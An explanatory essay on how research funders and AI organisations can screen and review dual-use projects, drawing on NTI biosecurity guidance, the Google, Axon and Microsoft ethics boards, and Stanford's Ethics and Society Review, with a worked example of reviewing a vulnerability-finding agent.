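In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, a tool for research funders. Under this guidance, the funder screens proposals and asks the researchers for any missing information, so the applicant doesn't make the first decision. The funder screens only shortlisted proposals that have passed a scientific merit review. This saves work, but it also means that the funder already likes every project it screens.

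The first step, rapid screening, begins by asking whether the research takes place entirely on computers. If it doesn't, the funder asks whether the proposal involves any of the following:

- a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic
- a change to a biological agent that would make it better able to cause large-scale harm
- an agent whose ability to spread widely or cause severe harm is unknown

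If all the answers are no, the proposal gets only the usual checks. One yes sends it to the second step, a detailed assessment.

There the funder estimates how much harm could result and how likely it is. The questions about the size of the harm include versions of the seven effects, and whether someone could repurpose the knowledge to cause harm intentionally. The questions about likelihood concern the procedures, the laboratory, its safety staff and its track record. The funder then asks whether a safer experiment could produce similar knowledge, and whether the same money could bring comparable public health benefits in some other way. This last question is unusually demanding, because a project can fail it even if its benefits exceed its risks. To go ahead, research that could cause widespread harm must meet four requirements:

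- The researchers will work safely, securely and responsibly.
- They have minimised the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards.
- They expect substantial public health benefits soon and have a plausible plan to share them fairly.
- No safer research could achieve the same ends.

In the third step, the funder checks the laboratory's safety standards, its security plan and its plan for handling sensitive results before publication. The researchers also need a plan to pause and notify the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. If the funder cannot control a critical risk, the work should not proceed.

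The tool has no questions for computer-only projects. A funder that answers yes to the first question learns that guidance is "still under development" and that it should use whatever guidelines it already has. NTI also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, and promises a separate framework for it. Yet NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), the funders' agreement that the tool supports, had already suggested reviewing computational proposals with potentially harmful applications.

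The order of the questions makes this gap worse. A funder using the tool would stop assessing a proposal to use a computer to design a virus with unknown properties before reaching the question about unknown risks. An AI organisation that borrows the tool should ask the second set of questions about every project, whether or not it involves a laboratory.

### Lists and judgement

A researcher can check a list in a minute, and two people who check the same project will usually get the same answer. A manager who wants a project to go ahead can't easily argue that plague is not on the list. But somebody has to know about a hazard before adding it. The 2012 list had no coronavirus when the Covid-19 pandemic began. No list of known pathogens could have included mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Scientists fear they could threaten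 natural life. The 2026 policy covers them, but by name, in a note to the first of its seven effects.

Screeners who use judgement can catch hazards that nobody has listed yet, but researchers then struggle to predict what will need review. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a reprinted Chinese news feature, reports that the US government paused 40 projects in 2025 under the executive order and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is dangerous, so some of the pauses may have been reasonable, but it is hard to believe that half of the country's most worrying pathogen research was about this one disease. NIH's short definition left out how much harm an experiment could do, so this is evidence against careless drafting as much as against judgement.

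The 2026 policy does include questions about harm, but scientists still complain that it is vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said in the same feature that it could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the government has defined whole categories of research too broadly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. These are predictions, since the policy was new, but a researcher who can't tell whether an experiment is allowed may well choose a different one.

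A sensible screen uses both a list and an open question. Anything on the list goes to review without argument, and the open question catches some of what the list leaves out. NTI's question about unknown risks adds a useful rule for doubtful cases, which is to treat not knowing the risks as a reason to look further.

An AI organisation could fit such a screen on one page:

1. Will the project use data about making pathogens, toxins or working software exploits?
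2. Will it build or test an ability for which we have set a capability threshold?
3. Is the customer, or any end user we know of, a military, intelligence or police agency?
4. Will we publish or release working examples of harmful output?
5. Could someone outside the organisation use the result, with little extra work, to cause serious harm?

A "yes" or "don't know" to any question would send the project to full review. The first four questions are a checklist, while the fifth calls for judgement. The third would have sent Project Maven to full review in 2017, even though Google supplied it through another contractor, without anyone having to forecast how the Pentagon would use it. Because this screen is for projects, companies need a separate rule for finished models. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, defines which deployments it covers.

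The page should stay short. Michele Garfinkel warned the National Academies workshop that researchers have little time to think about dual-use governance and may come to see it as one more item in the "bucket of things" that get in the way of research.

### What a screen saves and what it misses

Suppose an organisation receives 200 proposals a year, and 10 of them are seriously hazardous. Its screen catches 90% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190, so it flags 9 hazardous proposals and 19 others, and misses 1 hazardous one. If a full review takes 10 hours, the organisation spends 280 hours a year reviewing the 28 flagged proposals, instead of 2,000 hours reviewing all 200. Filling in the screening form, at fifteen minutes a proposal, adds only 50 hours.

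The figures are invented, so it is worth seeing what happens when one of them changes.

| Arrangement | Proposals reviewed | Hazardous ones among them | Hazardous ones missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 10 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Screen as described | 28 | 9 | 1 | 280 |
| Screen catches only 60% of hazardous proposals | 25 | 6 | 4 | 250 |
| Screen wrongly flags 30% of harmless proposals | 66 | 9 | 1 | 660 |

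If the screen catches only 60% of the hazardous proposals, it misses four times as many, but the reviewers' workload falls by 30 hours. A manager who watches only the workload would think the screen had improved. The opposite mistake is obvious, because when the screen wrongly flags 30% of the harmless proposals, review hours more than double and reviewers, and especially project leads, complain. An organisation that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its screen.

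Even the original screen flags about two harmless proposals for every hazardous one. Reviewers should tell project leads this, because a lead whose project has just been sent to full review may take the referral as an accusation.

With a broader question, the organisation might catch the tenth hazardous proposal. If the change also raised the share of harmless proposals flagged to 30%, reviews would take 670 hours, which is 390 more than before, or about ten weeks of one person's time. That extra time is well worth spending if the missed project could help someone start an epidemic, but hard to justify if the worst outcome is an embarrassing press story. How broad the screen should be therefore depends on which hazards the organisation means by "seriously hazardous".

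The calculation also makes misses look random, when in practice a fixed set of questions will keep missing the same kind of project. A funder that relied on NTI's tool alone could overlook hazardous computer-only projects every year, however carefully its staff filled in the form.

### Checking the project lead's answers

Most screens start with the project lead's own answers. This makes sense because the lead knows the work best and can answer in minutes, while an outsider would have to read the whole proposal. But the lead also has the most to lose if a "yes" sends the project to review. Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than deliberate lies. Someone who has spent a year planning a tool to help software maintainers thinks about how maintainers will use it rather than how attackers could, and may sincerely answer that it poses no serious risk.

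The 2026 US policy puts several checks on the investigator. The institution must confirm that each investigator has attested correctly, a named official certifies the application, and the funding agency looks for risky projects that the investigator and institution have missed. The national review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations at random each year, though this wording allows it to audit none. At the full rate, an investigator who wrongly answered "no" on one project would have a 25% chance of being audited, and one who did so on three projects would have a 58% chance of at least one audit.

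Institutions and investigators who break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy mentions deliberate false attestations, but investigators can also incur this penalty for failing to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody had anticipated. An uncertain investigator could lose funding by wrongly answering "no", but risks mainly delay by answering "yes". Cautious people will therefore flag almost everything, and the review body will spend much of its time on harmless projects. An AI organisation would do better to punish concealment and treat honest mistakes as evidence of how well the form works.

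In the example above, the screen leaves 172 proposals unflagged, and a quarter of them is 43. Auditing those 43 with full reviews would take 430 hours, more than the organisation spends on the projects it flagged. Checking each form against its proposal for one hour would take 43 hours in total and should catch most plainly wrong answers, though it could miss subtler ones.

Audits also help the organisation learn whether the screen works, which it can't learn from flagged projects alone. One year's result is weak evidence. The screen misses one hazardous proposal, and the auditors have a one-in-four chance of drawing it, so they will usually find nothing. With the worse screen, which misses four, they have about a 69% chance of drawing at least one. Three years of audits distinguish the screens more clearly. If auditors recognise any hazardous project they draw, they would find none in all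 three years about 42% of the time with the better screen and about 3% of the time with the worse one.

The auditors should choose projects at random, because if they pick the ones that look suspicious, they will search only for hazards they already have in mind. When they find a hazardous project that passed the screen, they should work out which question ought to have caught it. If no existing question could have caught it, the form needs a new one.

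## Setting up the review body

An organisation needs a body to review the projects that screening flags. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sets out five choices in creating one: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. The paper is written for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, but a university department has to make the same choices, and getting one wrong can make the body fail even if the other four are sound.

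### Responsibilities

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs a review body might do. It could advise the company's directors, oversee model releases and publications, help assess risks, check how well the company manages risk in general, interpret its principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. For dual-use projects, the central job is narrower: to read each flagged proposal or contract and determine whether it should go ahead and on what conditions.

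A body that only gives directors strategic advice may never see a particular contract. At Google, such a body could have spent 2017 discussing research priorities without hearing about the Maven contract. But each extra duty has a drawback. Schuett and colleagues warn that if other teams rely on the body to assess risks, they may assess them less thoroughly themselves. And if reviewers help to redesign a project, they will later have to judge their own advice. It would be simplest for the project team to write the first risk assessment and for the reviewers to look for what the team missed.

 

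### Inside or outside the organisation

An internal review body consists of employees, while an external one is a separate legal entity or a group of outsiders working under contract. Employees know the work and can ask colleagues what a system does, but they also depend on the people whose projects they judge. In 2022, for example, Twitter fired several members of its ethical AI team and effectively closed the team.

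Outsiders can oppose a product without risking a promotion, but they mainly see what the company shows them. Managers may leave out information, send documents late or bury the important page in a long file, sometimes without meaning to.

Two AI-related bodies have unusually strong legal foundations. Meta's Oversight Board rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has agreed by contract to follow its decisions. A trust that Meta funds several years in advance pays the board's costs. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. When a company breaks a contract, courts usually order it to pay compensation and rarely force it to do what it promised, whereas the holder of special shares can normally enforce the rights attached to them.

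Neither body reviews research projects, and doing so would require people who can read a technical proposal within days. A mixed body seems best for that work. Employees would do most of the reading, and a few outsiders would see the same documents and have full votes.

### Members, and Google's council of 2019

Existing AI ethics boards have had between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can cover more fields and divide more cases among its members, but it has more trouble reaching agreement. A board that reviews dual-use projects needs people who understand the technology, people who know how an attacker or an army would use it, and a lawyer. The organisation's leaders should be able to remove a member for misconduct but never for a decision they dislike.

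The first appointments to a review body are the riskiest, as Google found. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to review the company's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. The eight also included Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

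Within a week, one invitee had declined and Google staff were petitioning for James's removal over her views on gay and transgender people, as Bergen reported in *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

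Google went wrong on the membership of its ethics council, particularly in how it selected members, as several experts told MIT Technology Review for *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted that Google had not explained its criteria. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, criticised it for not telling members whom they would be working with. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, compared the council to a legal panel with only one lawyer on it.

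Google had some reason to want a range of political views on the council. A council made up only of people its staff liked would have had little standing with much of the country. But without published criteria, Google could not show why it needed James rather than another conservative, and employees could judge the choice only by her record. Google could have published the criteria first, asked a small committee to choose the members, and told every candidate who else was on the list before anyone accepted. Some employees would still have objected to James, but Google could have answered them by pointing to the criteria.

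The council closed before its other weaknesses could affect its work. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, called a seat on it "an unpaid, toothless position".

### Decisions, and Axon's board

Many executives will refuse to create a review body that can issue binding findings, because those findings can stop an executive who is determined to go ahead with a project. An organisation's staff may therefore have to choose between an advisory body and none. One compromise is to make findings binding on project teams but not on the chief executive.

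The voting rule also has a large effect. Suppose a panel has five members, each of whom independently objects to 10% of harmless projects and 60% of seriously hazardous ones.

| Objections needed to block a project | Harmless projects blocked | Hazardous projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One (approval must be unanimous) | 41% | 99% |
| Two | 8% | 91% |
| Three (a majority) | 1% | 68% |

In this example, a simple majority lets through nearly a third of the hazardous projects, while requiring unanimous approval blocks two in five harmless ones. The percentages are invented, and the gaps between the rules are narrower in practice because real reviewers influence one another. But when the possible harm is an epidemic, letting any two members block a project looks like a good trade-off.

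Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an advisory board that worked fairly well for about four years. Its members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they influenced Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

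The board then spent more than a year considering Axon's plan to arm drones with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only when it might let them avoid firing a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them against a gunman. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles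 required". *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (MPR News, 2022) reported Smith's defence that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety.

Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. The Markup reports that the board had twelve members, the number needed for an 8–4 vote, although Schuett and colleagues say it had eleven.

Members of Axon's ethics board had accepted that their advice was not binding, and Axon had rejected it before. This time Smith did not consult them, and they could only plead with him and then resign. Even an advisory body therefore needs one binding rule, that nobody may announce, fund or sign a project within its remit until the body has reported or a time limit has passed. Leaders should find this easier to accept than a veto, because they can still disagree with the report. The remit should also treat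 a new use as a new project, since Axon's board had studied a drone for officers who would otherwise shoot, and Axon then announced one for schools.

The resignations led to a pause. By the time of its 2022–23 annual report, Axon had not shipped a Taser drone to any client. But in April 2023 it still described armed robots as an opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Meanwhile, it had set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive vice-president, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". Board members can use resignation to put pressure on a company only once, and the company then chooses their replacements.

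### Time, money and information

The organisation in the earlier example had to review 28 flagged proposals a year at ten hours each. A council like Google's, with four meetings a year, could not do this. Even with eight-hour meetings, members would have just over an hour for each proposal, and a team flagged the day after a meeting would wait about three months for the next one. Raicu made a similar complaint about Google's plan, citing how fast companies develop AI. A review body needs people who do this work every week, even if the full membership meets less often.

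Axon's board officially met only twice a year, with contact in between, but the Policing Project at New York University's law school did research for it and drafted its reports. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting attended. Payment allows people to serve who can't afford to work for nothing, though a member who comes to rely on the money may hesitate to annoy the company. Funding the body several years ahead, as Meta does, reduces that pressure.

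Reviewers also need the right to request documents and to question engineers without a manager present. A modest budget for outside specialists helps, because few standing bodies will include both a virologist and an expert on software exploits.

### Review boards in practice

Many organisations already run boards that review algorithms, usually with less publicity than Google or Axon. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, of the 35 they contacted. They held the interviews between July and September 2023 and chose practitioners over executives and marketing staff. Eight interviewees, including everyone in the health sector, described a board.

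| Sector | How members join | What the board reviews | Its power over a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Volunteer | Depends on risk | None |
| Technology | Volunteer | Documentation | None |
| Health | Volunteer | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Volunteer | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Part of the job | Everything | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Volunteer | Projects whose developers ask | None |
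| Finance (two boards) | Part of the job | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Consensus |

All three boards whose members serve as part of their job can stop a project, compared with two of the five that rely on volunteers. Eight boards are too few to prove a link, but the pattern makes sense, since an organisation that gives a board this power will probably also give its members time to use it. One interviewee found it hard to get timely work from volunteers whose main job came first.

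Ten of the 17 respondents said that integration with an organisation's existing bodies and methods helps internal governance succeed. Banks, for instance, added algorithms to their existing risk reviews. Six named support from leadership, and one of them said, roughly, that if your boss cares, you care. The most common obstacle, which 13 mentioned, was the tension with profit. For dual-use work, integration could mean that the legal department will not release a contract for signature until the review body has recorded its finding. This step would have sent Maven to review without anyone having to remember a separate ethics procedure.

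These are opinions about what works, and most of the interviewees could not say how they would know. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one finance board treated the absence of public failures as success. That is a poor measure, because an ineffective board may also go years without a public failure. It would be more informative to count the projects that reviewers changed or stopped, and to compare them with what random audits find among unflagged projects. The study is also only indirect evidence about dual-use projects, because most interviewees understood responsible AI as preventing harm, discrimination or bias. A board that is good at finding a biased lending model may not know how someone could weaponise a protein model.

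The boards varied in speed. One financial firm approved low-risk cases almost instantly and complex ones in two weeks to a month, while a health organisation could take more than a year to review a tool that used electronic patient records.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's process is among the best documented at a large AI company. It began in the Aether Committee, an internal advisory group that Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded in 2016. In 2019 it moved to a permanent Office of Responsible AI, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website.

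Under the criteria in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), staff must report a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Because misuse counts, the criteria also cover dual-use projects that have a harmless purpose.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how an earlier version of the process handled one case. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition to check drivers at traffic stops, to speed up prison check-in and to verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. An employee submitted all three uses through a central form. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who links local teams to the central office, gathered the facts and looked for earlier decisions on similar cases. The Champ and the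 office then referred the uses to a working group of experts.

The working group decided each use separately. It rejected the use in traffic stops because neither the technology nor the safeguards were mature enough to limit the harm from mistaken matches. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before extending it. A single decision on the whole contract would have blocked the prison uses or allowed the traffic stops.

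At Microsoft, reviewers set requirements that project teams must follow, but senior leadership decides novel, high-impact cases. This compromise gives the reviewers authority over the teams but not over top executives.

Microsoft supported more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). That is nearly nine a week, far more than a part-time council could handle. Over 30% concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Reviews of AI for scientific research had already become more common in 2024. For those, reviewers usually start with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the work and how, and design the safeguards around it.

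The figure of 450 measures workload, and a process that approved everything could produce the same number. According to Horvitz's website, reviews have led Microsoft to decline or limit some customer engagements, but the site gives no count. The 2026 report describes sensitive-use reviews of two products, an office agent and a health assistant, and both were later released.

### The charge of public relations

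Some critics think companies create these bodies mainly to look responsible. After Google closed its council, the writer Adam Greenfield told MIT Technology Review that he could not imagine such a panel blocking what the market demands. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute was less dismissive, but argued that outsiders cannot tell whether a board is "just another rubber stamp" unless the company publishes its selection criteria and the board's role. Four people interviewed by Hadley and colleagues also worried that governance could become marketing. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

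The charge is too sweeping. Axon dropped products that its board opposed, and Microsoft turned down part of a police contract. These accounts come from the board's members and from Microsoft, but nine people who gave up paid seats in protest were plainly not there as decoration. What Axon's history does support is a narrower suspicion, that a company will take advice until it conflicts with something the chief executive badly wants. An outsider can look for signs of this by asking:

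- Has the organisation published the body's remit, its powers and how it selects members?
- Is the person who leads it independent of management?
- Can it stop or delay a project, and has it ever done so?
- Does it meet often enough for the number of projects it receives?
- Does it publish its recommendations, and does leadership reply to them?

Piper proposed the last of these for Google's next attempt, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). Google's council would have failed on selection criteria alone. Axon's original board, which had an outside chair and public reports, would have done well on most of the list and poorly only on the question about delay. Its successor does worse. In September 2023, The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports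 had disappeared from it too.

Full publication is harder for dual-use projects than for police cameras, because a detailed explanation of why reviewers stopped a project could show a reader how to cause the harm. A review body can still publish how many projects it approved, changed and refused, give its reasons in general terms, and share the complete record with the directors or an outside auditor.

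## Reviewing a research proposal

A review body needs a routine for reviewing proposals. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a good example to study because its founders built it for AI research, published its form and evaluated its first year. It began in 2020 as a condition of grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and the call for HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires it.

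### How the Stanford review works

Applicants attach a one-page statement to their grant proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggests that they describe each risk, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a specific way of applying that principle in the research design. The form's dual-use example is a sensing algorithm that an employer or an authoritarian government might use for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to run the algorithm on the user's own device and keep the data there.

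The organisers insist on commitments because early applicants, according to Bernstein and colleagues, would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

Stanford HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the ethics panel only the proposals it wants to fund, so the panel has far fewer to read. In one round, 272 teams competed for 29 grants (Stanford HAI, *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking*, 2026).

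The panel consists of faculty from a range of departments, including computer science, anthropology and medicine. At least two members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. Each reader rates their concern from 1 to 5 and comments on whether the team has identified the main risks and designed the project to address them. The researchers never see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which to recommend immediately and which to send back.

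When the panel returns a proposal, the team replies in writing, the panellists read the reply, and the chairs write the response. If emails don't settle the matter, they hold a meeting. The first comments are anonymous and the chairs handle everything afterwards, so that reviewing doesn't damage panellists' relationships with colleagues at their own institution. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* website, and the team's replies, including any new commitments, become addenda to its statement.

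HAI releases the money only when the process is complete. The panel's finding is advisory, and if the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides. But nobody can skip the review, which is the protection Axon's board lacked.

### The first 41 proposals

In its first year the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller seed grants. The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

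In one case, researchers proposing a seed project on sensing stress at work recognised that oppressive employers and governments might use the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After meeting with one of the chairs, the team explained how it would protect its data, but did not address what a company might do with the technology later. The team then committed to explaining the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this as appropriate to the level of risk. It is a weak safeguard, since an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore the explanation.

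Bernstein and colleagues also counted the kinds of risk that came up in the 35 seed proposals. The panel's column covers risks the researchers had not raised.

| Kind of risk | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or users | 18 | 6 |
| Harm to research participants, a matter for other committees | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people left out of the design | 13 | 8 |
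| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Loss of privacy | 4 | 1 |

Panellists identified a new risk in 26 of the 35 proposals but suggested a way to reduce a risk in only six. In interviews, researchers' most consistent request was for more help, and a medical researcher said that "the hard stuff is figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is". Panellists could meet part of that request by telling teams how worried they are, which they already record in their private scores.

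### Did the review change anything?

The organisers surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and heard from 23 projects (66%). Their charts show 26 respondents, of whom fifteen (58%) said that the review had influenced their project's design, though five of the fifteen agreed only "somewhat". With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Bernstein and colleagues give a figure of 67% for researchers whose proposals the panel had sent back, but that group had only six respondents, four of whom reported an influence.

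All the respondents were willing to go through the review again. Everyone who had been through the exchange would do so voluntarily, while 37% of the others would do so only if HAI required it.

In interviews with sixteen researchers from fifteen projects, only four could name something concrete they had changed. One of these was considering rebuilding a project on smart buildings around how to protect privacy. Six said it was too early to point to a change but expected one. Five reported no change, and the last said the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

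The evaluation relied on self-reports without a comparison group, and the organisers had no record of the researchers' earlier plans or attitudes. All the researchers worked at one university, the survey received no response from a third of the seed projects, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which the panel had sent back. The evaluation is therefore decent evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review and that some will change their plans. It does not show whether the review would prevent a dispute like the one over Maven, because nobody counted disputes.

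### What the organisers learned later

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much university research. Congress had directed the NSF to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in its reviews of scientific merit, as UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains.

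Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the HAI projects, second only to bias, at 80%. In the first year, dual use came up in at most 18 of the 35 seed proposals (51%), though the organisers may have counted differently by 2024.

In one dual-use case described in the letter, a team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic. The team realised from the examples on the form that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the intended uses and to monitor how people used the tool, but the panel thought this was not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the ESR for more help.

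David Magnus, one of the panel's chairs, said in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers kept asking how to prevent misuse but "had no idea of what to do". The panel had no ready answer either, so he and his colleagues wrote a framework for biomedical AI. It recommends measures such as restricting access to a model and setting protocols for stopping a project when its risks outweigh its benefits. A new review body should also expect questions it can't yet answer, and set aside time to write guidance on the hazards it keeps meeting.

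The organisers advised NSF to ask about possible harms in the statement of social benefits that applicants already write. They also thought that adding one or two people to an existing merit panel might take less time than creating a separate process. For unusual projects, they suggested recruiting specialists. A company could similarly include a security expert in the meeting where it already allocates staff and computing power. The letter includes no new figures on how many projects the review changed.

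The idea has spread slowly. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had begun asking the ESR to look at projects outside the grant process, and that ESR staff were extending the review to other areas of engineering. But another HAI programme, in its *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, asks for an ethics statement of only one to three paragraphs. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme used a similar process on a much larger scale. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants filled in a checklist, at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and serious cases received a deeper assessment.

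### An agent that finds software flaws

Suppose a university team asks for $75,000, the maximum HAI seed grant, to spend a year building an AI agent that searches open-source software for security flaws. The agent proves that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Volunteers maintain much of this software and cannot afford security audits, so the work could do a lot of good. In its statement, the team concedes that attackers might misuse the agent, but says that criminals already have similar tools and that it will release its code responsibly.

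The two panellists are a computer security researcher and a political scientist who studies hacking by governments. They send the proposal back, because it plays down the risk and "responsibly" commits the team to nothing. They ask:

- Is the agent better at finding flaws than tools that anyone can already get?
- Does it have to write working exploits?
- What could it reach while it is running?
- Who will repair the flaws it finds?
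- Who will be able to copy it?

Either answer to the first question undermines the team's argument. If the agent is better than existing tools, criminals do not already have a tool as good. If it is no better, misuse would add little harm, but the team could help the volunteers just as much by running an existing tool on their software. The team agrees to test its agent against public tools on the same code and show the panel the results.

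The security researcher points out that an input that crashes a program is often enough to prove a flaw, and is much less useful to an attacker than a working exploit. The team objects that some flaws cause no crash, such as a login page that lets a visitor skip the password. They agree to use crashes as the normal proof, and exploits only for flaws that the team cannot demonstrate any other way.

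The team had not thought about repairs at all. If the agent finds 40 flaws a month and the volunteers can repair ten, after a year the team will hold a list of 360 unrepaired flaws, and anyone who steals the list won't need the agent. The revised statement follows Stanford's form:

| Harm | Principle | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker obtains the agent | Only people with a defensive purpose should have access | The agent stays on a restricted server with named users, and the team releases nothing before the panel has seen the comparison |
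| The agent breaks into a live system | Test only on copies | Its network connects only to the language model and the test machines |
| Unrepaired flaws pile up | Search no faster than maintainers can repair | The team reports flaws privately, and the agent stops searching any program with ten unrepaired ones |
| Exploits leak | Use the least dangerous proof | Crashes are the normal proof, and the team deletes any exploit once the maintainer has confirmed the repair |

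The panel adds a condition that HAI will pay half the grant now and the rest once the security researcher has inspected the test network and read the comparison. This is stricter than Stanford's procedure, in which researchers receive their funds once the review is over. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) supports the stricter condition, because it found that authors at an AI conference often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and dropped them after the paper was rejected. If the panel had already released all the money, it would have little leverage over a team that did not keep its promises.

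The panel should recommend refusal if the team insists on releasing the agent whatever the comparison shows, or if a sponsor wants to keep the flaws secret for its own use. It should also recommend refusal if the team plans to search equipment that its owners cannot repair for years, such as some hospital devices, and has no other way to protect it, because the search would then produce a list of ways to break in and very few repairs. The panel should not recommend refusal just because an attacker would want the agent, since the same is true of most good security tools.

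The political scientist might believe that nobody should ever automate the writing of exploits. If so, the panel should tell the team that no test would resolve the objection. If the organisation's leaders share the belief, they should adopt it as a red line.

### Empty statements

Critics expect researchers to meet any such requirement with boilerplate, and plenty of evidence supports them. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to discuss its broader impact. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. The shortest consisted of "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. Authors also tended to discuss good effects more than bad ones. The conference replaced the requirement with a checklist the following year,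 but *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that long checklists teach researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy.

A reviewer's objections may not help if they come late. Nishi and colleagues followed papers that reviewers at another conference, ICLR, had flagged for ethical concerns and that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found 446 that the authors later resubmitted or posted elsewhere. The authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 of these, and had mainly changed the wording in another 153. Only 76 (17%) had a relevant change to methods or procedures. The study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of flagging, but most of the experiments were over by the time a reviewer saw the paper.

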